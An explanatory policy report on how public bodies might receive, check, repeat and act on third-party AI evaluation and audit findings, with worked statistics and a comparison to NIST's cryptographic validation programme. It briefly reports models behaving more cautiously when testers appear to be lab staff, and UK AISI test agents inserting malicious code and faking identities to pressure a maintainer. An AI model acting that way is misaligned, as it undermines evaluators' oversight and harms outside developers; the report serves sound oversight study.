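# Government roles in receiving reports from third-party AI evaluators and auditors

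## Who tests AI systems from outside, and who in government could receive the results?

In third-party AI testing, organisations independent of AI developers examine the developers and their models. In industries with a long history of outside testing, a public or private authority approves a tester, the tester examines a company or its product, and the findings go to the company, a public body, the public, or some mix of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points to financial auditing as a model, in which a board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. Outside organisations already do a lot of AI testing, but by December 2026 systems for approving testers and delivering their findings to government had barely begun to form.

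The case for outside testing is mostly about developers' incentives. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, judges whether its own model is safe to release while competing with rivals to release first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside such companies to narrow a review or sign off early. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) lists two benefits of using outsiders: they have fewer conflicts of interest, and they bring expertise the company may lack.

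### Testing a model and auditing a company

A third-party evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In August 2026, for example, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI-laboratory staff. Any evaluation is harder to rely on if the model treats testers differently from customers.

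An auditor checks a developer's practices and claims against a law, a standard or the developer's own published rules. The non-profit METR did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which the company assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed "assurance levels", at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

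Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring both models and organisations, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. The narrower usage, in which evaluators test models and auditors check companies, is worth keeping because the two give a government different information. An evaluation produces a measurement. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that to use a measurement, a reader needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies in another setting. A public body with access to the model and enough computing power could in principle repeat the test. An audit produces a judgement about whether a company did what it promised, and checking that judgement requires renewed access to the company.

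Success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. A model can pass every test even if its developer poorly guards its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both kinds of finding also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

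### Four kinds of public body

Four kinds of public body might take in such findings. They differ most in what they can force anyone to do.

| Kind of body | Ordinary work | What it can normally compel | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement institute | Develops test methods and standards | Nothing; companies take part by choice | NIST (United States), National Physical Laboratory (United Kingdom) |
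| Accreditation body | Checks whether testers are competent | Evidence from testers that want its recognition, which it can withdraw; nothing from developers | NVLAP, a programme inside NIST |
| AI testing institute | Tests models itself, often before release | Usually nothing; it works through agreements with developers | CAISSI (United States), UK AISI |
| Regulator | Enforces a law | Documents and answers, with fines or orders for breaches, as far as its statute allows | The European Commission's AI Office |

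The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a good example of the first kind of work in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), researchers can submit a model, and NIST tests it on data the model has not seen, in a closed environment meant to keep test questions from leaking into training data. Participation is voluntary. The first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Britain's National Physical Laboratory is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 its new Centre for AI Measurement asked the public for evidence, partly to decide which testing problems to tackle first, as Crick reported.

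AI testing institutes are a newer kind of body. Their government staff test models themselves, so the government gets the results directly. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the American and British institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes can influence developers this way without legal force, but only as long as companies agree to take part. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments could do most of the auditing themselves, because few can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with new models. They would leave the audits largely to private organisations and have governments set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent work.

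In the United States, NIST holds three of the four roles, all but the regulator's. It is the national measurement institute, and it houses the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which NIST (2010) called an "independent, self-contained program". CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reports directly to NIST's director. If NIST received an outside evaluator's report, its staff could judge the method, but they could not fine the developer or order it to withdraw a model. For that, they would need to refer the finding to an authority that can investigate or punish.

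### Accreditation and licensing

Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester is competent to carry out specific kinds of test. A licence is legal permission to do the work. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can usually keep testing, though customers may stop accepting its results. An auditor that loses a required licence must stop work. Lawmakers can make voluntary accreditation work much like a licence by accepting reports only from accredited testers.

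Much of the world's accreditation rests on standards from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Three of them matter most here:

- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the accreditors themselves, including impartiality, competent assessors and a consistent way of reaching decisions.
- ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories, which must show that their staff are competent, their methods valid and their results reliable.
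- ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and judge whether it meets stated requirements.

A model evaluator is most like a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. An auditor of a developer's safety practices is more like an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020, because so much of the work is professional judgement. Both standards are general and neither contains a method for testing a language model, so someone else has to supply one, which is difficult for AI.

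NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* explains that NVLAP opens a programme for a field of testing after requests and a demonstrated need. Each programme has its own test standards and protocols, and assessors judge a laboratory's competence in that particular kind of work. Fields on NIST's list of NVLAP documents include airborne asbestos, thermal insulation, and cryptographic and security testing. Cryptographic and security testing is probably the closest to AI, and a 2026 bulletin on the same list announces a pause in new applications for it.

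No standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, Krywko wrote in September 2026. An assessor reviewing an AI auditor would therefore have little to check the work against. Evaluation has a similar problem, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the tester intends.

It is also unclear what a competent audit team looks like. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Few organisations other than the developers could meet that standard. A government could still license auditors before audit methods are settled, but the licence would then be better evidence of an auditor's independence and experience than of the accuracy of its results.

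### The bodies and their names

The American testing centre has had three names, and documents under all three still circulate. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Carvao, 2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Carvao saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

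According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". With that change, the center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, uses the new acronym.

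The federal order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it covers only non-statutory documents of the executive branch (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). California's governor responded with an order keeping "artificial intelligence" in use across state agencies. Readers comparing federal and state papers on AI testing will therefore find two terms for the same technology.

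According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is meant to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Its listed tasks do not include receiving reports from outside testers, although an agreement with an evaluator could presumably provide for this.

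Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government research and testing body, and the two have run joint tests. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can demand information and impose fines. Two American states have also given public bodies a role, Illinois through its emergency management agency and Attorney General, and California through its Government Operations Agency.

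### The position in December 2026

Most outside testers who get more than public access to a frontier model get it from the developer, under contract. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation in outside testing was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, as any user can, without seeing its internal workings or the company's documents. Assessments mostly covered a model at one point in time, with much less attention to how the company managed risk. Developers' public reports sometimes did not name the evaluators.

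The Federation of American Scientists argued in September 2026 that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by the developer or by vendors the developer selects. This is an overstatement, because the American and British institutes have also run tests, but it is close to accurate for the private market. Outside evaluators may get deeper access. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside frontier companies, and said that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Under his proposal, the company would still be the one granting access. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture".

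Few laws require anyone to send findings to government, and those that do are new. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028. The developer hires the auditor and sends the state a redacted copy of the report.

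California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. While the bill was pending, an analysis for a California Assembly committee noted that the state had enacted no requirement for independent AI audits. The law directs the Government Operations Agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no duty on developers to hire an IVO, so California has begun by providing for the approval of testers and has left demand for their services to other laws or the market. Federal proposals, including the draft Great American AI Act, are not law.

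No known country has accredited AI testers file their reports with a national standards body. The evidence for this is fairly strong in the United States. Brundage and colleagues called in January 2026 for an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, and the Federation of American Scientists was still proposing one in late September. Under the two state laws, reports go to state agencies, not to NIST. The evidence is weaker for other countries, where a small national scheme could exist without having drawn much attention abroad. The nearest existing practice is accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certifier reports to the client that pays for the audit and does not routinely report to the national standards body.

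## What can a public body do with an outside tester's report?

No agency is known to have a settled routine for handling reports from accredited AI testers, but public bodies already do many of the steps separately, such as running tests, comparing developers and publishing results. A hypothetical case can show how the steps would fit together.

Suppose a private evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The evaluator builds 20 simulated networks and lets the model attack each one ten times. The model succeeds in 18 of the 200 runs, or 9%. The evaluator sends its report to a national measurement institute, which has no power to compel or punish anyone. The table lists what the institute's staff could do, in roughly the order they would do it.

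| Step | Product | Power or permission | Access and skill | Possible without regulatory power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report and check it is complete | A dated record and a list of gaps | None to receive a report; a contract or law to demand missing items | Secure storage, a technical reader | Yes |
| Judge the method | An opinion on what the result can support | The evaluator's consent to share its records | Transcripts and settings; measurement scientists | Yes, if the evaluator cooperates |
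| Repeat key tests | A second result | The developer's consent, unless the model's weights are public | The same model version, the tasks, computing power; cyber specialists | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Rank by urgency | A priority and a deadline | None | Knowledge of real threats, sometimes classified | Yes |
| Warn or refer | An alert, or a file for an enforcer | Permission to share confidential material | Lawyers, contacts in other agencies | In part: the institute can pass a finding on but cannot order a remedy |
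| Compare developers | Results on a common scale | Permission to pool results | Similar tests of several models; statisticians | Yes, where the tests are comparable |
| Revise standards | New test methods or guidance | None, for voluntary standards | Findings from many testers; standards writers | Yes |
| Check the testers | Scores that identify unusual results | The testers' consent; power over their approval to impose consequences | A fixed model and reference results | In part: the institute can score testers but not bar them |
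| Publish | A public account | The right to disclose | Security and legal editors | Yes for its own results; in part for other people's |

### Logging the report and judging the method

A logged AI test result is of little use without an exact record of what the evaluator tested, because developers often change a model without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings come with explicit assumptions and expire automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. They also want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

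In the invented case, the staff notice that the report gives the model's commercial name but no version number, and the total number of successes but no count for each network. The institute can ask the evaluator for both missing details. If the evaluator refuses, the institute can only record the gaps and give the result less weight.

The closest thing to an agreed checklist for judging a tester's method is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that an international network of government AI testing bodies wrote for third-party evaluators. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start and justify their choice of tasks. They should check that the test is not so easy that all leading models score near the top, and that it is not already in the model's training data. If a computer program or another model does the grading, evaluators should compare a sample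 of its grades with human judgements. They should also record every change they make to the prompts.

The checklist would cover only part of this case. NAAIMES wrote it for automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out "agentic" evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although NAAIMES notes that many of the same practices apply. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which the institute most needs help with.

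The staff therefore have to decide for themselves what claim the 9% can support. One useful precedent is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access. They limited their claim because the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. If the invented evaluator's 20 networks also lack defenders, its report supports a similarly limited claim.

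### Repeating the test

Repeating a test takes more money and cooperation than any other step. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public. For other models, the institute needs the developer's help and may need more than ordinary customer access. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models without their system-level safeguards, which customers cannot switch off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

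Suppose the developer agrees, and the evaluator hands over its 20 networks. The institute also runs the model ten times on each and gets 34 successes in 200 runs, or 17%. The difference is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance alone would produce, is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 200) ≈ 0.033, or about 3.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 1.5 to 14.5 points. This range excludes zero, so at first sight the two laboratories' results differ by more than chance would explain.

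That calculation treats every run as a separate piece of evidence, but ten attempts on one network are closely related. If the model can already exploit the network's flaw, it may succeed nearly every time. If it can't, it may fail all ten times, and the later failures add very little evidence. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) warn in *Beyond Point Estimates* that such repeated measurements compound the problem of reporting a score without its uncertainty. They think the omission matters most when someone uses the score to decide whether a model meets a required standard.

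To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per network and ρ measures how alike the attempts on one network are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the institute had built 20 networks of its own instead of borrowing the evaluator's, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is then 3.7 times as large, the standard error rises to about 6.4 points, and the interval runs from about −5 to 21. The 8-point gap could easily be due to chance differences between the networks each laboratory built.

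Using the same networks removes much of this problem, because a hard network is hard for both laboratories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such item-by-item comparisons because they cancel the noise that both sides share. Suppose the institute finds that all 16 extra successes come from two networks, where the count rose from one in ten to nine in ten. Chance is a poor explanation for jumps that large, so something in the two set-ups must differ. But with only two of 20 networks affected, the institute cannot estimate precisely how large the gap would be on other networks. When each network counts as one observation, the standard error is about 5.5 points and the interval again includes zero.

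### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST has published a method for problems like this one, known as NIST AI 800-3. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply statistical modelling to AI benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse:

- Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test. Here it would be how often the model breaks into these 20 networks.
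- Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Here it would be how often the model would break into networks of this type.

Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it accounts for chance in which questions the test's builders chose. The usual calculation averages the scores and divides their spread by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST found pairs of models that clearly differed in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government deciding whether one model is more dangerous than another usually cares about generalized accuracy, so it should expect more ties than a published ranking shows.

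NIST demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model. It gives each question its own difficulty, treats those difficulties as a sample from a larger population, and estimates them together with each AI model's ability. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates were close to ordinary averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. However, the method requires more assumptions, and an evaluator can check only some of them against the data.

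The same method can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at one question. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading tables and a task about logical fallacies, but their repeated answers to a single question were more consistent on the table task. For a dangerous ability, this consistency could matter more than the average score. Suppose two models each score 17% at breaking into networks. If the first always breaks into the same 17% of networks and never into the rest, an attacker gains nothing by trying again. If the second has a 17% chance on every network, independently each time, it would get into a given network at least once in ten tries about 84% of the time.

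The institute's statisticians can't do any of this analysis if the report contains only totals. They need the counts by network that the institute requested at the logging stage.

### Finding out why two laboratories disagree

The first causes to check are the model version, the tools available to the model, the prompts, and the time or computing allowed. Checking the version takes the least effort because it only requires comparing records. That comparison should include whether safeguards were on.

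Joint exercises between national AI institutes give some idea of how much the other causes matter. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores on a benchmark of school mathematics problems initially differed by more than five points, although all three teams used the same general prompting method. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

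On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team measured a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. So legitimate choices by competent government laboratories can produce a gap of more than nine points, which is larger than the gap in the invented case.

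The network's third exercise included cyber tests much like those in the invented case. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models on 40 tasks from one hacking benchmark and 79 from another. They made ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and raising the randomness of the output reduced success for one of the two models.

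The intervals stayed wide even with ten attempts. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, as expected when attempts repeat the same tasks. On the larger benchmark, one model solved 49% of tasks in some attempts but not in others, and for the other model the figure was 57%.

The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. On the larger benchmark, a keyword search found signs of environment problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Keyword searches are crude, so the true shares may differ. One task's instructions named the wrong file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A model may sometimes score low on a dangerous task only because the test was broken, and the staff need transcripts to tell when that has happened.

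The evidence on time and computing has changed since then. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, produced almost no extra successes, but they cautioned that stronger models might behave differently. In 2026, UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes both measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. By July, the Kimi K3 assessment allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network. For current models, the token limit is probably the first thing to check after the version.

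In the invented case, the time limit explains the difference between the two results. The evaluator stopped each run after 30 minutes, while the institute allowed two hours. The two networks with the large jumps in success both require a long search for a password file. When the institute repeats its test with the 30-minute limit, it gets 20 successes in 200, close to the evaluator's 18. Both laboratories measured correctly, but an attacker is unlikely to stop at 30 minutes, so the institute's 17% is the better guide to the danger.

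### Ranking, warning and referring

The urgency of a 17% success rate depends on facts outside the test. The staff need to know whether the model is already on sale, whether the developer can fix the problem, and whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. UK AISI and CAISI noted that before July 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed the simulated attack that Kimi K3 finished once. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. If the new model is no better than those, withdrawing it would do little for network security. If it is far better, the institute should mark the finding as unconfirmed and warn people before finishing its statistical analysis.

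Governments have done little of this ranking for AI so far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The institute can rank reports without legal power, but it needs staff who understand real attacks, and they may need access to intelligence that a standards body does not normally hold.

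Warning another agency about a danger only helps it prepare, unlike referring a case to an enforcer. In the invented case, the institute would warn the developer and the national cybersecurity agency, which could then urge companies to fix the flaws the model exploited. The institute would have nothing to refer based on the success rate alone, since a model's ability to hack is not usually an offence by its developer. If the developer had told customers that its model could not carry out such attacks, a consumer-protection authority might be interested.

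*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that existing regulators could handle many of the risks uncovered by reports of harm after a model's release, without new powers specific to AI. It also suggests that reviewing regulators' existing powers would show where gaps remain. A measurement institute could use such a review to decide where to send each kind of finding.

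If a public body that relies on goodwill refers test results to an enforcer, developers may stop offering access, and evaluators that depend on those developers for work may write vaguer reports. The body can reduce these risks by saying in advance which findings it will refer, but it probably can't eliminate them.

### Comparing developers and revising standards

A public body that receives reports on many developers' models can see whether a weakness is widespread, which a single evaluator may not be able to do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results in this way, using two years of the institute's own tests of frontier models.

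Pooling reports from different evaluators is harder. If three evaluators report rates of 9%, 12% and 17% for three models, the order may reflect only different time limits. NAAIMES recommends that graders, scoring criteria and rubrics always be the same across models. An evaluator looking for each model's best performance may need to adapt the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

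The Kimi K3 assessment shows what comparing models under the same conditions can reveal. On 41 tasks about turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight Chinese model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber rating a wider interval than the other models' ratings because Kimi K3's was based on a single benchmark.

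Revising standards is a core part of a measurement institute's work. In the invented case, the institute could add one sentence of guidance asking evaluators to report the time limit and give results for each task. A single report is a weak reason to change a standard unless several evaluators' work shows the same flaw. NIST already takes in outside findings through public comment. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers sent NIST their results on the reliability of AI agents, as evidence for its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what its users can do.

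### Checking the testers

Other fields have a standard way to check whether a laboratory measures well, called a proficiency test. A coordinator sends the same sample, such as contaminated water, to many laboratories, and each measures it without seeing the others' results. The coordinator then compares each result with a reference value, which may come from an expert laboratory or from the middle of the participants' results. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist.

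Coordinators often turn each answer into a z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by the spread they consider acceptable. A score less than 2 from zero passes, a score between 2 and 3 from zero is a warning, and a score 3 or more from zero is a failure. Suppose the institute gives seven testers, including itself and the original evaluator, the same frozen model and the same 20 networks, and they get 9%, 15%, 16%, 17%, 17%, 18% and 19%. With the middle value, 17%, as the reference and an acceptable spread of 3 points, the evaluator's 9% has a z-score of −2.7, which is a warning. The institute can run this exercise with volunteers, but only an accreditor or licensing authority could suspend a tester that kept failing.

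The 2024 exercise is the closest AI testing has come to this. Three laboratories measured the same model on the same benchmark and compared results. But they met every week, debugged their code together and corrected their answers, so the exercise was more like shared training than an examination. The laboratories were government institutes, and their right to do testing work did not depend on the outcome.

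The later exercises moved further from the proficiency model. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third had a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, again across languages. Singapore ran the main tests on one platform, and the other institutes mostly translated tasks and labelled the results. Seah and colleagues report that two models acting as agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of cases on average. Because there were 156 tasks per language and each was run only once, they put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

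The most useful result for checking testers is how often graders disagreed. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people graded it separately. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. People also disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor. An institute could run a cheap proficiency test by sending the same transcripts to every evaluator and comparing the grades, without needing access to the developer's model.

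Setting a reference value is harder for AI than for water. Laboratories measuring lead in water are all trying to find the same true number, but when testers measure a dangerous ability, the middle result may be too low because most of them didn't try hard enough to bring it out. In the 2024 reading test, the British and Singaporean scores were closer to each other than to the American one, but the American team came nearest to showing what the model could do. A coordinator should therefore investigate a high outlier as carefully as a low one, and raise the reference value if the high result is confirmed.

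### Publishing

In the invented case, the institute could publish both success rates, the two time limits, the number of networks and runs, and the intervals. It should keep the networks secret because they contain working attack routes, and because later models might learn the answers in training, which would ruin the test. The institute can usually publish its own results, subject to any agreement it signed to get access, but the evaluator's report may belong to the developer that paid for it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

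### Should government check private testers or test models itself?

Those who want government mainly to check private testers argue first that few governments can hire enough specialists to do the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee the private firms. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. A small public staff could then influence hundreds of tests a year instead of running a few dozen.

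The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of US federal agencies, so neutral technical oversight by those agencies will erode. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would use industry fees to help finance accredited auditors and would assign them to developers. Assigning auditors would deal with the most obvious weakness of private testing, that companies choose who examines them. But because the clearinghouse would be federal, it would still face some of the political pressure that the Federation worries about.

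Direct testing also carries risks. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had misbehaved during its routine tests. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. A private laboratory could have the same accident, but the state is responsible when it happens in a government laboratory, whose tests are meant to prevent such harm.

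The case for governments running their own tests starts with the weakness of the private evaluation market. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the science of private evaluation and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A government that only reads private reports would have trouble noticing if this happened.

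Government testers can also examine models whose developers never hired an evaluator. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for making its weights public. It is not obvious how a system of audits paid for by developers could have produced this assessment. But direct testing of closed models still depends on the developer's consent. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing American models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

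Several programmes already mix the two approaches. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI produced to help government agencies judge a model's risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts can contribute test data to NIST's new evaluation programme, and NIST then runs leading models on the data and returns comparative results. Private experts supply the test in both programmes, but in NIST's the government also controls how the test is run, so it would have caught the 30-minute limit.

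The strongest argument for private testers is that they can run more tests than governments are likely to. But checking their work well requires people who can run the tests. In the invented case, nobody reading the evaluator's report would have learned that the success rate nearly doubled with more time. A government that leaves most testing to private firms therefore still needs a laboratory that can repeat some of it, and should choose carefully which tests to repeat. If an evaluator files 20 reports, two of them badly wrong, and the government repeats the tests from two reports chosen at random, it has only about a one-in-five chance of picking a bad one. It would do better to start with reports on the most dangerous abilities and those whose reassuring results depend on short time limits or little effort at prompting.

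## How have such arrangements worked in other industries?

NIST already receives reports from accredited private laboratories through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). The laboratories test cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* (2009) describes a joint effort with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in which government staff review every laboratory's submission. The staff issue a certificate if the module meets the federal standard, FIPS 140-3.

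The NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program dates from 1995. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that US federal agencies, many private companies and some foreign government bodies require this validation before they buy a cryptographic product. NIST cannot order a company to have its product tested, but under these purchasing rules a company that skips the test loses federal customers.

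### One report's path to a certificate

The product's maker hires and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has the same conflict of interest as an AI evaluator under contract to a developer. To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited by NVLAP, sign a research agreement with NIST, and follow rules of conduct that forbid it to misrepresent its accreditation, according to NIST's *Testing Laboratories* (2017). NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) allows a laboratory to belong to the company whose product it tests if the laboratory is "organizationally independent".

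When testing ends, the laboratory sends its documents with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes what happens next. NIST collects a fee. Its staff then do a quick check, called triage, and return the report if they find problems. The report then waits for reviewers, who send the laboratory a single set of comments that may call for more documents or tests. Once both sides have resolved the comments and made a final check, staff assign a certificate number and publish the result.

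sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page on a website that tracks NIST's public list, follows one Amazon Web Services module through the process.

| Stage | What happens | Began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | The report stays in the queue | 24 May 2025 | 329 |
| Review | Government staff read the report and write comments | 18 April 2026 | 25 |
| Comments with the laboratory | The laboratory answers and, if necessary, runs more tests | 13 May 2026 | 9 |
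| Comments with the programme | Government staff check the answers | 22 May 2026 | 14 |
| Finalization | Both sides make a last check | 5 June 2026 | Less than 1 |

The report spent at least 377 days on the list, 87% of them in the queue. It was with government staff for 39 days. This module's wait was not unusual for the programme. In January 2026 the programme's manager, David Hawes, told an advisory board that the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

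The programme has few reviewers for the number of laboratories. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (2025) counted 23 laboratories worldwide and estimated that about 15 people worked on the government side. Lawlor's company, Lightship Security, is one of the testing firms, so these figures come from an informed source outside the government. At the lowest of the four security levels, a typical validation took about a year, of which testing took only two to four months.

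### How a backlog grows

In a hypothetical case, a receiving body gets 40 reports a month and its staff clear 30. The backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, which is four months' work. Hiring enough people to clear 40 a month would only stop the backlog from growing. To eliminate it over the following year, staff would have to clear 50 a month.

Poor reports also use up reviewers' time. Suppose 40 reports arrive each month and the staff can do 30 reviews, but one report in three needs a second review after corrections. Each report then takes an average of one and a third reviews, so the staff finish only 22.5 reports a month. After a year, 210 reports are waiting, which is more than nine months' work. Better reports would reduce this backlog as much as extra reviewers would.

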